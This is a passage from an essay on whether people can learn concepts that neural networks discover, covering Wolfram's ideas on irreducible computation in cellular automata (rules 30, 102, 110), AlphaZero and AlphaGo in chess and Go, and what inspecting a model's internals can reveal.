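The last outcome is the hardest to establish, because people may fail to learn a concept only because it was taught badly. Wolfram suggests that a regularity might be visible only in a three-dimensional volume, where people struggle even to tell fluffy clouds apart. A better display could then make such a concept learnable. He thinks that when a network can find a regularity, some picture would quite likely make it obvious to us, but he gives no evidence for how often this is true.

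Whether people can use a concept also depends on which aids they are allowed. Under rule 102, a cell's colour after 1,000 steps is the sum, modulo 2, of 64 starting cells. Nobody could see this sum at a glance in a row of cells, because changing any one of the 64 reverses the answer. But a person with a pencil and a list of the 64 places can work it out in a minute or two. Test designers should therefore specify whether people must recognise the concept unaided or only apply it correctly.

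Wolfram, in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, calls a concept robust if it survives translation from one mind to another. He thinks the human idea of excitement may carry over to dogs but probably not to the weather, which he also counts as a kind of mind. The third and fourth outcomes make this testable for machines, since success on new cases shows whether the translation worked.

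On present evidence, the first two outcomes are most likely for systems that learn from human data and answer human questions. New concepts are more likely where a system has far more experience than people, as AlphaZero does, or has senses that people lack. People have also learned from machines in Go, where professional players adopted the early 3-3 invasion, an opening move near a corner of the board, from Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo.

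### What one can learn by looking inside a model

When a model relies on a concept, an investigator can find the variable that represents it, collect examples where that variable is high or low, and teach the distinction to someone who has never seen the model, who can then use it in new situations. Schut and colleagues tried this with chess.

An investigator can learn much less from a model that simulates step by step. If a network predicts rule 110 by applying the rule row by row, a perfect inspection would recover the rule's eight-entry table, and the investigator could also record the output. But the best explanation of why a certain cell is black after 1,000 steps might be the whole history of the cells that influenced it. Wolfram makes this point about AI in general, saying that we can look inside and see a few steps but can't expect to find a simple explanation of the outcome.

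A short description of the model's behaviour would not change this because, as Wolfram Science notes, a compressed description of a pattern doesn't on its own imply a shortcut.

A network that learned to forecast an unfamiliar material by simulating it might contain the rule by which the material's parts interact, which could be a valuable discovery if nobody knew it before. People can also search the network's output for regularities that the network never used. For example, the right-hand edge of rule 30 follows a simple law, even though a program that runs the rule does not contain that law. In such cases, investigators find the concept by studying the process and use the model only as a source of data.

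Many systems combine concepts with simulation. During a game, AlphaZero searches tens of thousands of positions a second, using a network to estimate which are promising. A grandmaster can learn something from these estimates but can't reproduce the search. An investigator can estimate how much the network has to teach by limiting how many steps the system may take and measuring how well it still performs. If a chess program still finds most of its good moves without searching ahead, its network probably contains patterns worth extracting. If it loses its strength, the investigator will learn more from the lines of play found by the search than from the network's initial evaluations.
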